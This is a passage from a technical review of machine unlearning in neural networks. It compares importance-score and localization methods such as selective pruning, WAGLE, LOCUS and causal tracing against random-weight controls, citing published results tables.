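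*On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2026) removes this ambiguity with a much simpler task. Its dataset pairs every color with every shape exactly once, giving 16, 64 or 256 pairs. A small network learns to assign a probability to each pair. After training on all the pairs, it should give them equal probabilities. If "red circle" is missing from the training data, its probability should be close to zero and the others should still be equal. Because the correct result of every deletion is known, Luo and colleagues can test a method on every possible request.

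The test samples pairs from the edited network and flags a deletion if the requested pair appears unusually rarely. With 256 pairs, the sample has 1,020 draws, so a pair still in the network should turn up about four times. A method covers a request if the test flags the requested pair at least 90% of the time after that request, and at most 5% of the time after a request to delete any other pair. The second condition catches methods that damage the neighbors of the deleted pair. The table gives the average detection rate and the share of requests covered.

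| Method | Detected, 16 pairs | Covered, 16 pairs | Detected, 256 pairs | Covered, 256 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 2.2% | 0% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Retrained | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| SSD | 2.2% | 0% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Training on both sets, all weights | 100% | 60.4% | 100% | 16.5% |
| Same training, only weights selected by SalUn's score | 19.9% | 0% | 26.7% | 0% |

SSD had no detectable effect with the usual $\alpha = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$. Its detection rate matches the roughly 1.8% chance that a pair still present never appears in 1,020 draws. With 16 pairs, each pair is 6.25% of the data, so SSD selects a weight only if it is 25 times as important to the forgotten pair as to the others. With 256 pairs, the required ratio falls to about 10, so the size of the forget set no longer explains the failure. Either very few weights passed the threshold, or shrinking them did not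 lower the pair's probability.

The last two rows come closer to isolating the value of the weight selection. Both methods train for 80 steps with the same objective, which lowers the probability of the requested pair and maintains those of the others. One method can change every weight, while the other can change only the 10% with the largest gradients on the requested pair. This restriction cut the detection rate from 100% to between 20% and 27% and reduced coverage to zero. With 256 pairs, it also raised the worst false alarm rate from 15% to 25%, so it did not protect the other pairs. Changing fewer weights may take more steps to produce the same effect. In a wider set of tests, five of 28 configurations covered all 256 pairs, but only after 800 steps.

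This task is an extreme case, because every pair shares its color and its shape with many others and the network is tiny compared with an image classifier. Most of the other approximate methods in the 256-pair comparison also covered no requests, including several that use no importance scores. Still, privacy law is most likely to produce requests like these, to forget one record among many similar ones. They are also the requests with the fewest weights specific to the forget set, which importance-based methods depend on finding.

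## Ablation experiments on language models

Retraining is rarely practical for a large language model, so much of the evidence comes from ablation, in which researchers delete or edit the high-scoring parts and measure what the model can no longer do. The targets are usually broader than a single photograph, ranging from one fact to programming in general.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the hidden units behind individual facts in BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks. They gave the model prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __" and scored each feed-forward unit with a form of integrated gradients that changes only one unit's activation $a_j$ at a time. With $P$ as the probability of the right answer, the score is

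$$\text{score}_j = a_j\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(s\,a_j)}{\partial a_j}\,ds = P(a_j) - P(0).$$

Apart from approximation error, a unit's score is the probability lost by deleting that unit. Deleting the high-scoring units together therefore mainly checks that the effects of single deletions carry over to joint ones, and is not an independent test of the score.

A unit may score high because of a prompt's wording, so Dai and colleagues used about nine differently worded prompts for each fact. They kept the units that scored at least a fifth of the maximum on most prompts. They also adjusted the cutoff for each relation, such as "capital of", until its facts had between two and five units on average. The overall average was 4.13 units per fact, out of 36,864 in the model. This small number results from these settings and doesn't show how many units a fact depends on.

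Setting the chosen units to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Doing the same to the most active units changed it by less than 2%. The score can clearly be used to find units that contribute to the answer. But a 29% fall would lower a probability of 0.60 to about 0.43, and the model might well still give the right answer.

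Dai and colleagues also tried to erase four whole relations. For each relation, they zeroed the value vectors of the 20 units that appeared most often among its facts. The table gives the model's perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 28 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 28 equally likely words.

| Erased relation | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Rise on other relations |
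|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | 1.1% |
| Citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | 4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | 4.3% |
| Place of work | 58 | 140 | 10.1% |

The edits were fairly selective, but they erased little. After losing its citizenship units, BERT was still far better at predicting citizenship than the unedited model was at predicting places of birth. A perplexity above 1,000 for places of birth and occupations suggests that the model knew little about them to begin with.

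In a last experiment, they edited the value vectors of about four units to replace one answer with another. The new answer became the model's top choice for 34.4% of facts, compared with none when they made the same edit to random units. This shows that the chosen units are a good place to write in a new answer, but the model may have stored the old one elsewhere.

### Selective pruning

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, moved from single facts to a whole skill, computer programming. Their method, selective pruning, needs no gradients. For each hidden unit it records the activation $z$ on every token of a sample $D$ and takes the average size:

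$$I(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}|z(d)|, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{I(D_{\text{forget}})}{I(D_{\text{retain}})+\epsilon}.$$

The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Pochinkov and Schoots reason that most units are close to zero on most text, so a large activation suggests that the unit is contributing something. They also tried the share of activations above zero, the standard deviation and the root mean square, but the average size performed well most consistently. The root-mean-square version gives the same ratio as Wanda scores would for the weights leaving a unit, so selective pruning is close to Wanda in reverse, applied to whole units. Like that ratio, the selective pruning score ignores the size of the outgoing weights, so deleting a high-scoring unit may change almost nothing.

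The procedure deletes the 2% of feed-forward units with the highest scores by setting their incoming and outgoing weights to zero. It then recalculates the scores on the pruned model and repeats, for up to 50 rounds, until no units are left. Recalculating should expose backup units. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, deleting the same number of units all at once worked about as well for light pruning, but with heavier pruning, accuracy on code sometimes rose as the researchers deleted more units. Repeated pruning was slightly better overall.

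The forget set was code from GitHub. The retain set was the Pile, a large general text collection, without the documents labeled as coming from GitHub. Accuracy was the share of next tokens that the model's top guess got right. In OPT-6.7B, a Meta model with 6.7 billion parameters, pruning that lowered accuracy on code by about 80% also lowered accuracy on general text by about 20%. When the drop on general text was limited to 5%, accuracy on code fell by about 35%. Perplexity rose 64-fold on code and doubled on general text, so the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, rose six times as much on code.

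These results show that some units matter much more for code than for other text. Ablating those units is less impressive as a way to edit a model for real use, since a 20% loss on ordinary text is severe.

Code also contains many easily predicted tokens, such as spaces, brackets and line breaks, so a model could lose a lot of accuracy on code just by getting worse at predicting its layout. Pochinkov and Schoots therefore repeated the measurement without the 50 most common tokens, and counted a prediction as right if the correct token was among the model's top ten. The separation between code and general text was slightly larger on this measure, so the damage went beyond the most common tokens. They leave open whether pruning removed knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text formatted as code.

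Separating Python from other code was harder than separating code from general text. This may be partly because the general code collection contains Python. Programming languages also share many conventions, so few units may be specific to one language. The results of pruning also depended on the task in Vision Transformers, where it separated birds well from the other classes of a large image dataset.

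#### Feed-forward units and attention units

Selective pruning also works on attention units, the individual numbers an attention head outputs after combining information from different positions. To compare the two kinds of unit, Pochinkov and Schoots subtracted the accuracy lost on general text from the accuracy lost on code and recorded the largest difference over the 50 rounds.

| Model | Feed-forward units | Attention units |
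|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |

In OPT, pruning feed-forward units separated the skills about twice as well, while in Pythia there was no real difference. Deleting whole attention heads did worse than deleting individual attention units in all three models where this was tried. The figures are somewhat optimistic because each is the best of 50 rounds, chosen after the fact.

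Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout explains the pattern. OPT, Galactica and RoBERTa were trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, while Pythia was not. They had expected the opposite result, because a network trained with missing units might spread each skill over more of them. But these models also differ in their training data and design. OPT, for instance, is the only one of the four with ReLU units, whose output is often exactly zero. Training the same model with and without dropout would be a much better test.

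### What deletion can establish

An experiment that pruned too much shows the limits of this kind of evidence. Pochinkov and Schoots used their method to make Llama 2 7B, another Meta model, produce fewer toxic comments. Deleting 0.5% of its feed-forward units and 0.5% of its attention units reduced the share of toxic outputs from 1.5% to zero. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%. A second round of the same size reduced the MMLU score to 0% and raised perplexity above 100,000. The researchers suspect that this round deleted a few feed-forward units with very large activations, which later steps need in order to scale their inputs properly.

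The model needed those few units for everything it did, but they can hardly have contained everything it knew. Similarly, deleting the units behind code shows that the network needed them, given its other weights at the time. It does not show that they alone held the skill, since the model may have needed many other units just as much, or that the rest of the network couldn't take over after a little more training. Pochinkov and Schoots expect pruning to eradicate a skill more thoroughly than methods that cover it up, but they did not test how quickly further training brings the skill back, because of the cost.

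Ablation can also make a unit look more necessary than it is. Some attention units normally switch between two values that may both be nonzero, so setting such a unit to zero can give later layers an input that never occurred in training. Part of the damage may come from this unusual input rather than the loss of information. Pochinkov and Schoots tried to correct for this by adding back each unit's average contribution, but it did not work well in early tests.

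A score that works on one task may not work on another. When the goal was reversed, to forget general text and keep code, some versions of the attention score did worse than deleting units at random.

### Choosing which weights to train

Some methods for language models use scores to choose which weights gradient-based unlearning may change, as SalUn does for image classifiers. *WAGLE*, short for weight attribution-guided LLM unlearning, is a method of this kind from Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*. They set out to estimate how changing a weight would affect the forget objective if the model then readjusted to keep the retain loss as low as possible, much as Optimal Brain Surgeon does for pruning. Their score is

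$$S_i = w_i\,g_{f,i} - \frac{1}{\gamma}\,g_{r,i}\,g_{f,i},$$

where $g_{f,i}$ and $g_{r,i}$ are the gradients of the forget and retain objectives and $\gamma$ is a constant. The product $w_i\,g_{f,i}$ is the SNIP score with its sign. The other product is meant to account for the readjustment.

The derivation gives the score only weak support. Taken literally, the setup would give every weight a score of zero, because a model that can readjust freely can undo any small rescaling. If the experimenter multiplies a weight by 0.9, the model can divide it by 0.9. The formula gives nonzero scores only because it leaves out the part of the readjustment that restores the weight. It also replaces the whole Hessian with the single number $\gamma$, which removes the interactions between weights that made Optimal Brain Surgeon accurate.

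The choice of $\gamma$ strongly affects how the method ranks weights. Jia and colleagues set it to $10^{-6}$ for two of their four tasks, TOFU and WMDP, and to 10,000 or more for the others. At $10^{-6}$, the readjustment term is the larger term whenever a weight's retain gradient exceeds a millionth of the weight's value. Because the method ranks weights by the size of the score, it then favors weights with large gradients on both datasets. Selective dampening would usually leave such weights unchanged. They may be a better choice here because the training that follows includes a retain loss, which can move a shared weight towards a value that suits both goals.

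The results on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, were strong. The table shows average results on the biology and cybersecurity questions for Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters.

| Training method | Weights it may change | Accuracy on WMDP | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 54.0% | 58.2% |
| Gradient difference | All | 34.4% | 44.6% |
| Gradient difference | Chosen by WAGLE | 31.3% | 55.3% |
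| NPO | All | 31.3% | 37.5% |
| NPO | Chosen by WAGLE | 29.7% | 50.3% |

With WAGLE, both methods removed slightly more of the targeted knowledge and preserved 11 to 13 points more general knowledge. A weaker edit would have removed less, so changing fewer weights did not simply weaken the edit. The gains were smaller on TOFU, the dataset of invented authors. Jia and colleagues report that average utility there rose from 0.56 to 0.62 with NPO and almost didn't change with gradient difference. Training randomly chosen weights removed nearly as much of the targeted knowledge. They also searched for the best fraction of weights to train for each task, so a new task would need its own search.

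Choosing weights by their general importance, without considering the forget set, greatly reduced forgetting. When Jia and colleagues limited NPO to the weights that Wanda would keep, the average forgetting score on TOFU was 0.33, compared with 0.96 when NPO could change any weight.

MemFlex, the method in *To Forget or Not?* (2024), uses gradients to select whole modules of the network, which is much coarser than selecting single weights. It is meant to prevent over-forgetting, the loss of knowledge that the model should keep. *To Forget or Not?* suggests extending the selection to individual neurons for more precise unlearning.

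*SIMU* (Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur, 2025) selects individual neurons to train. It adapts the knowledge-neuron score to models that predict the next token, sums the score over the forget set, and selects the feed-forward neurons that exceed a fixed share of the highest score in their layer. A second-order optimizer, which uses curvature estimates to set its step sizes, then trains those neurons along with all the attention weights. *SIMU* does not compare the scores with scores from a retain set.

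On TOFU, this restriction mostly improved either forgetting or retention while worsening the other. In Llama 2 7B, it raised exact-match accuracy on retained authors from 72.25% to 78%, but also raised accuracy on forgotten authors from 10.25% to 20%. In OLMo-1B, a smaller model, it lowered accuracy on forgotten authors from 22.75% to 10.25% and on retained authors from 78% to 75.5%. The overall score used by Agarwal and colleagues improved in both cases, by less than 0.001 for Llama and by 0.02 for OLMo.

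### Rescaling an update

Importance scores can also adjust an existing update. In task arithmetic, the experimenter trains a copy of the original model on the forget set alone and records the change in each weight as a task vector. Subtracting this vector from a model trained on both the forget set and the retain set should remove what the model learned from the forget set, but it often removes too much because learning about different authors, for example, changes many of the same weights.

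Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, multiply each entry of the task vector by a factor between 0 and 1 before subtracting it. Let $g_f$ and $g_r$ be a weight's average gradients on the forget and retain sets. They offer two versions of the factor:

$$W_{\text{grad}} = \frac{|g_f|}{|g_f|+|g_r|}, \qquad W_{\text{Fisher}} = \frac{g_f^2}{g_f^2+g_r^2}.$$

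If a weight's forget gradient is three times its retain gradient, the gradient version applies 75% of the change and the Fisher version applies 90%. If the ratio is reversed, they apply 25% and 10%. If the gradients are equal, both apply half. The two versions rank the weights in the same order because both depend only on the ratio of the gradients. Comparing them therefore tests how sharply to separate the weights, not which measure of importance is better. The Fisher version also squares each gradient after averaging it over the data, the shortcut that distorted some of the earlier dampening results.

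Cai and colleagues calculate the gradients on the original model, before it has learned about any of the TOFU authors. This avoids gradients that shrink towards zero once a model has memorized its data, though they found that using the trained model made a negligible difference. The table shows their results for a Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters, averaged over the removal of 1%, 5% and 10% of the authors. Forget quality is on a logarithmic scale here, so 0 is the best possible value.

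| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | Extraction strength, forget set | Extraction strength, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | −11.81 | 0.599 | 0.726 | 0.737 |
| Retrained | 0 | 0.596 | 0.064 | 0.748 |
| Plain task vector | −6.17 | 0.495 | 0.059 | 0.207 |
| Rescaled, gradient version | −0.69 | 0.556 | 0.072 | 0.376 |
| Rescaled, Fisher version | −0.87 | 0.562 | 0.080 | 0.414 |

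Rescaling brought every measure closer to the retrained model's value except extraction strength on the forget set, which was already close. But the edited models could reproduce only about half as much of the retained answers as the retrained model. Model utility hardly reflects this loss because it also covers real authors and general facts. In the three-billion-parameter model, the rescaled edits kept more of the retained text, with extraction strengths of 0.56 and 0.61, compared with 0.89 after retraining.

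Some of the improvement comes from making the update smaller, regardless of which weights it changes. When Cai and colleagues multiplied the whole task vector by one constant, the best constant gave reasonable results, but small changes to it made a large difference. Random factors gave very erratic results. Deleting the smallest entries of the task vector worked poorly when the model had to forget 10% of the authors. The gradient-based factors did better than all of these, and the researchers could estimate them nearly as well from a fifth of the data.

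### Finding modules by swapping activations

In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) look for the parts of a model responsible for a skill by intervening on its activations before they edit any weights. Their method, LOCUS, starts with pairs of prompts, each containing a hazardous question from WMDP and a harmless one on the same topic with similar wording and length.

For each part of the model, Das and Roy run both prompts and swap that part's activations between them. They measure the gap between the right answer's raw score and the average score of the other answers. If activations from the harmless prompt shrink the gap on the hazardous question, the part was necessary in that run. If activations from the hazardous prompt widen the gap on the harmless question, the part was partly sufficient. The importance score adds the two effects. For example, if the swaps lower the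 hazardous question's gap from 5 to 2 and raise the harmless question's gap from 1 to 2, the score is $3+1=4$. Das and Roy keep the top 20% of layers, then the top 20% of the attention and feed-forward blocks within those layers, then the top 20% of the weight matrices within those blocks.

Ablation is closer to causal evidence than a gradient is, because it measures the effect of a large change. It still doesn't show where knowledge is stored, since activations also contain information about the prompt's subject, and a component may score high only because it passes that information along.

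The edit itself has two stages. In each chosen matrix, the researchers find the input directions that best distinguish the hazardous prompts from the harmless ones, and remove from those directions whatever overlaps with ordinary text. If the columns of $Q$ are the remaining directions, the new matrix is

$$W' = W\,(I-\lambda QQ^{\top}),$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At $\lambda=1$, the matrix no longer responds to those directions at all. With an input of (3, 4) and a single direction (1, 0), it would respond as if the input were (0, 4). This could remove knowledge, or it could just stop the matrix from recognizing hazardous questions.

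After this projection, 100 training steps raise the loss on hazardous text. These steps change only the top 1% of weights in the chosen matrices, ranked by the size of the weight times its gradient, and avoid directions that would affect the retain loss. The 1% figure can be misleading because it excludes the projection, which can alter every weight in those matrices.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. Retained utility is the model's performance on five general benchmarks as a share of its original performance.

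| Method | Average accuracy on WMDP | Retained utility |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 62.1% | 100% |
| Gradient ascent | 39.8% | 87.4% |
| Gradient difference | 41.3% | 91.2% |
| Editing of internal representations | 42.9% | 94.0% |
| LOCUS | 38.9% | 95.8% |

Two smaller models from Google and Microsoft gave similar results, with WMDP accuracy near 40% and retained utility of 95.1% and 95.5%. Guessing would give about 25% accuracy, so ordinary questions could still draw out much of the knowledge after the edits. The utility figures for the other methods also look too high. Under gradient ascent, Qwen's accuracy fell by 14% to 17% on each of four benchmarks, and its perplexity on the fifth rose by 76%. Das and Roy report a retained utility of 87.4% for this case, but their formula gives about 79%, so the advantage of LOCUS may be larger than they report.

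Removing biology from Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 64.8% to 37.8%, while cybersecurity fell only from 61.7% to 61.2% and chemistry from 59.9% to 59.3%. The small drop in chemistry is surprising because biology and chemistry probably share a lot of knowledge. The edit may act on features that mark a question as a hazardous biology question and leave the shared knowledge in place.

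Das and Roy also varied the share of weights open to training. Qwen's accuracy on WMDP was 53.7% with 0.1% of weights trainable, 41.2% with 1%, and 38.8% with 5%. Retained utility was 96.1% with 1% trainable and 91.8% with 5%. Once they had chosen the matrices, Das and Roy could therefore achieve most of the available forgetting by training few weights. Removing the matrix-selection stage harmed the trade-off more than removing any other stage, and for small edits the chosen modules generally did better than the same number of random ones. But the top 20% of modules accounted for only 47% to 58% of the total causal effect, depending on the model.

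The parts of a model that an edit leaves unchanged may be enough to restore the skill. Das and Roy edited models with several methods until each scored about 40% on WMDP, then briefly trained them on material from the removed subject. Accuracy rose substantially in every case. It rose more slowly after LOCUS than after the method with the fastest recovery, a result they describe as "delayed rather than prevented recovery". Some of the recovery may be new learning, since the training covered the removed subject.

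## Controlled tests of whether the chosen weights matter

An edit can succeed for reasons unrelated to which weights it changes. Training a chosen 10% of a model's weights to forget something may work no better than training any other 10%, and the edit may spare other abilities only because it is small. Researchers can check this by repeating the edit on the same number of randomly chosen weights, or by planting new knowledge in weights picked in advance.

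### Tracing a fact and editing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing where a model stores a fact helps to edit that fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters and 28 layers, predicts correctly. They located each fact with causal tracing. They first added random noise to the model's representation of the subject until the model no longer gave the correct answer. In one example, the noise lowered the model's probability of answering "Seattle" for the location of the Space Needle from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the original activations of a few neighboring feed-forward layers and measured how much of the lost probability returned.

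They then replaced each fact with a false one, using an editing method called ROME that changes one feed-forward matrix, and repeated the edit at nine layers. If causal tracing shows where to edit, the edits should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects. But at layer 6, which ROME normally edits, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

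ROME may have been too successful for this to be a sensitive test. Its average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact by lowering the probability of the true answer. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but the tracing results never explained more than another 3.2%.

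They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. Each layer adds to the model's running representation of the text, so an edit to one layer may override what another layer contributes. Causal tracing could therefore correctly identify which activations carry a fact without showing where to edit. It also works on whole layers, so its failure doesn't necessarily extend to scores for single weights or hidden units.

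### Locating memorized text

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, tested scores for hidden units in two ways. In the first, they took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they trained a separate copy of the model until it memorized the sentence, changing only a random 1% of its value vectors. A good score should pick out the hidden units those value vectors belong to.

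The second test used text that the models had memorized in ordinary training. Each passage had a 32-token opening and a 48-token continuation that the model could reproduce almost exactly. For each passage, Chang and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring 0.5% of units in every layer except the lowest, then measured accuracy on that passage and on the other memorized passages. The table gives the results for Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. The last two columns are in percentage points.

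| Score | Planted units among the top 1% | Accuracy lost on the target passage | Accuracy lost on other passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 36.8% | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 39.9% | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 12.8% | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Size of activation times value vector | 7.9% | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random choice | 1.0% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Hard Concrete and Slimming come from pruning. Both freeze the weights and attach an adjustable multiplier to every hidden unit, then train the multipliers to preserve the passage while pushing as many as possible towards zero. The units that keep high multipliers are the ones needed for the passage. Chang and colleagues think these methods did best because they consider many units together. A brute-force score that deletes one unit at a time and measures the damage did much worse in the planted test. In GPT-2 XL, it found 4.1% of the planted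 units, compared with 29.7% for Hard Concrete. This agrees with the earlier theoretical point that the effects of single deletions may not sum to the effect of deleting the units together.

Every score did far better than chance, so the units it selected mattered for the passage. *Finding NeMo* (2024) found the same contrast in image generators that reproduce training pictures. Switching off about four random neurons lowered the similarity between generated and original pictures only from 0.83 to 0.80, whereas switching off about four neurons located by its method lowered it to 0.09.

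The selected units were less clearly specific to one passage. In GPT-2 XL, deleting the units selected for one mailing address also damaged the model's memory of other addresses, and the same happened with literary quotations. Chang and colleagues point out that either the score was imprecise or the model uses the same units for related passages. None of the five scores uses a retain set, so these results do not show how selective a method would be if it compared forget and retain scores, as selective dampening does.

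Chang and colleagues deleted units instead of training them because training can give any unit a new role, so it could succeed even at the wrong location. Deletion only removes what a unit already contributes. A random choice of weights can therefore be useless for deletion and still work well for gradient-based unlearning.

### Random value vectors in ordinary models

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) compared chosen weights with random ones in gradient-based unlearning. They fine-tuned two language models on TOFU's invented authors, then tried to remove a tenth of the data. They scored every value vector with three localization methods: the activation score from the previous table, MemFlex, and Jia and colleagues' WAGLE. For each method, they used NPO to train the roughly 10% of vectors it favored. For comparison, they trained a random 10% in the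 same way.

A fair comparison needs more than one stopping point because stronger unlearning usually increases forgetting and reduces retention. Lee and colleagues therefore trained each model until it had forgotten nearly everything it was meant to forget, then averaged its weights with those of the original model in 21 different proportions. For each mixture, they plotted forgetting (1 minus extraction strength on the forget set) against extraction strength on the retain set. They used the area under this curve as a trade-off score, where higher is better. They also recorded forget quality at the point where model utility had fallen to 95% of its starting value, again on a logarithmic scale where 0 is best.

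| Vectors trained | Trade-off score, Llama 3.1 8B | Forget quality, Llama 3.1 8B | Trade-off score, OLMo 2 7B | Forget quality, OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activation score | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random vectors did best in all four columns. In Llama's trade-off score, they led WAGLE by 0.004, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.005 across random choices. In OLMo, they led by 0.040 to 0.074, with a standard deviation of only 0.001.

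Some of the difference may come from the training settings. Lee and colleagues used a learning rate six times higher for the random vectors than for those chosen by the activation score or WAGLE. They adjusted the rates to bring each model close to complete forgetting, so the selected vectors may have needed smaller steps because they affected the forgotten answers more strongly. In that case the scores found sensitive weights, but the retained answers probably depended on them too. The random vectors were also spread evenly over the layers, whereas the selected ones may have clustered in a few. Randomly choosing as many vectors in each layer as the score selected there would separate these effects.

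Lee and colleagues had also changed two of the methods, since WAGLE normally scores single weights and MemFlex scores larger modules. They therefore ran three more comparisons between WAGLE and random choice in Llama:

| Change to the experiment | Trade-off score, WAGLE | Trade-off score, random | Forget quality, WAGLE | Forget quality, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of vectors instead of 10% | 0.526 | 0.521 | −16.82 | −14.34 |
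| RMU instead of NPO | 0.498 | 0.493 | −19.15 | −18.95 |
| Single weights, 80% trained | 0.532 | 0.536 | −13.54 | −11.40 |

In the first and third comparisons, both selections used the same learning rate, and WAGLE still had worse forget quality. The third comparison follows WAGLE's original procedure, but it is a weak test of which weights to choose because any two selections of 80% of the weights must share at least 60% of all the weights.

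*CLUE* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion about localization in general. It reports that, on tests of hazardous knowledge, methods that localize first, including WAGLE, preserve other abilities much better than methods that fine-tune without localizing. *CLUE* attributes this to leaving irrelevant neurons alone. But if the localized methods also change fewer weights, that alone could explain the result. To test whether the choice of weights matters, we would need to compare them with a random selection of the same size.

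### Facts planted in known value vectors

The random vectors may have won only because the scores picked the wrong ones. Lee and colleagues removed this possibility by deciding where the facts would go:

1. They fine-tuned all of a model's weights on the retain set. The result serves as the retrained model.
2. They picked 10% of the value vectors at random and taught the model the forget set by changing only those vectors, which they call the target region.
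3. They picked a second random 10%, with no overlap, and unlearned the forget set twice from the same starting model, once by changing only the target region and once by changing only the second region.

Restoring the target region to its old values would exactly reproduce the retrained model, so a perfect solution exists there. Training the second region can only counteract the planted facts.

They tried four objectives. Two of them, NPO and RMU, appeared in earlier sections. Weighted gradient ascent puts more weight on tokens that the model predicts confidently, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to prefer answers like "I don't know" to the original ones. The table gives the average trade-off score over five runs.

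| Objective | Llama, second region | Llama, target region | OLMo, second region | OLMo, target region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.605 |
| NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.437 | 0.439 |

The target region had no clear advantage. Counting forget quality as well, it did better in nine of the 16 comparisons, about what chance would give, and the smallest p-value was 0.31. A further test on invented personal records, such as phone numbers and email addresses, gave 0.482 for the target region and 0.473 for the other (p = 0.44).

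A high p-value does not prove that the two regions are equally good. The target region's largest apparent advantage was in forget quality for Llama with NPO, where it scored −8.56 and the other region scored −9.45. If the five runs in each group are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for this difference of 0.89 runs from about −1.6 to 3.4. The upper end is larger than the gap between random choice and any of the localization methods in the earlier Llama experiment, so single comparisons can't rule out a useful benefit.

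The p-values are also hard to interpret. For the trade-off score, the test randomly swaps points between the two curves and recalculates the areas. But all the points on a curve come from mixing the same two models, so they are not independent. The test gives little information about how much the result would change if the regions were chosen again.

The results across all the experiments are better evidence. Averaged over the four objectives and two models, the trade-off scores for the two regions differ by less than 0.001, and forget quality differs by about 0.05. The settings are not independent, but training the target region seems unlikely to have a large and consistent benefit.

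#### How the wrong region can work

Lee and colleagues considered whether their four objectives were too indirect to benefit from the right location, since they mostly score a model by its outputs and do not specify what values the weights should have. They repeated the experiment with a more direct objective, which trains the output of each feed-forward layer to match that of the retrained model. Changing the second region matched those outputs about as well as changing the target region did.

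A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose a layer has two hidden units, each with a one-number value vector that starts at 0. Planting a fact raises the first value to 3. On the forget prompt, the two units have activations of 2 and 1, so the layer's output rises from 0 to $2\times3 = 6$.

| Edit | Forget prompt, activations 2 and 1 | Rephrased prompt, activations 2 and 0 | Unrelated prompt, activations 0 and 1 |
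|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Return the first value to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set the second value to −6 | 0 | 6 | −6 |

Both edits remove the planted output on the forget prompt, but the second leaves it in place for the rephrased prompt and creates a new error on the unrelated one. In a large model, training can adjust tens of thousands of value vectors until together they cancel the planted output on many prompts with little damage elsewhere, but the planted values would still be in the model. Lee and colleagues did not test whether the answers returned after further training. That test might have revealed a difference between the two regions.

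### Personal data planted in scattered weights

Boglioni and colleagues ran such a test on models of one and seven billion parameters, using the planted profiles described in the first section. They mixed the profiles with ordinary text, which could change any weight. The forget set came from three of the six groups of profiles and the retain set from the other three, so the two sets used different weights, scattered throughout the network.

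To measure localization precision, Boglioni and colleagues scored each weight by how strongly the unlearning method edited it. Precision is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forget groups scores higher than a randomly chosen weight from outside them. A precision of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect. They calculated the score in several ways, including by the size of the change and by whether it reversed the change made during planting, and used each method's best result.

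They tested SimNPO, MemFlex, AlphaEdit (a fact-editing method related to ROME) and OracleGrad, which they designed for the comparison. OracleGrad is given the weights that the forget groups used and trains only those, with gradient difference. The table gives the results for email addresses in the one-billion-parameter model. Answer accuracy is the share of answer tokens that the model gets right, and the last column is in percentage points.

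| Method | Localization precision | Answer accuracy, forget set | Answer accuracy, retain set | Change on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% | −1.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.2 |

SimNPO unlearned most of the addresses while editing the right weights only slightly more than the others. Its precision was between 0.512 and 0.516 for all four kinds of personal data in both models. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that unlearning can work without targeting the weights where the data was learned.

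OracleGrad has high precision by design, because it can edit only the planted weights. AlphaEdit and MemFlex score at chance partly because they choose which parts of the network to edit, and the planted weights are spread about evenly across all parts. Boglioni and colleagues also checked precision within the chosen parts and found no improvement. Neither they nor Lee and colleagues tested a method that compares Fisher scores weight by weight, so neither study directly tests selective dampening.

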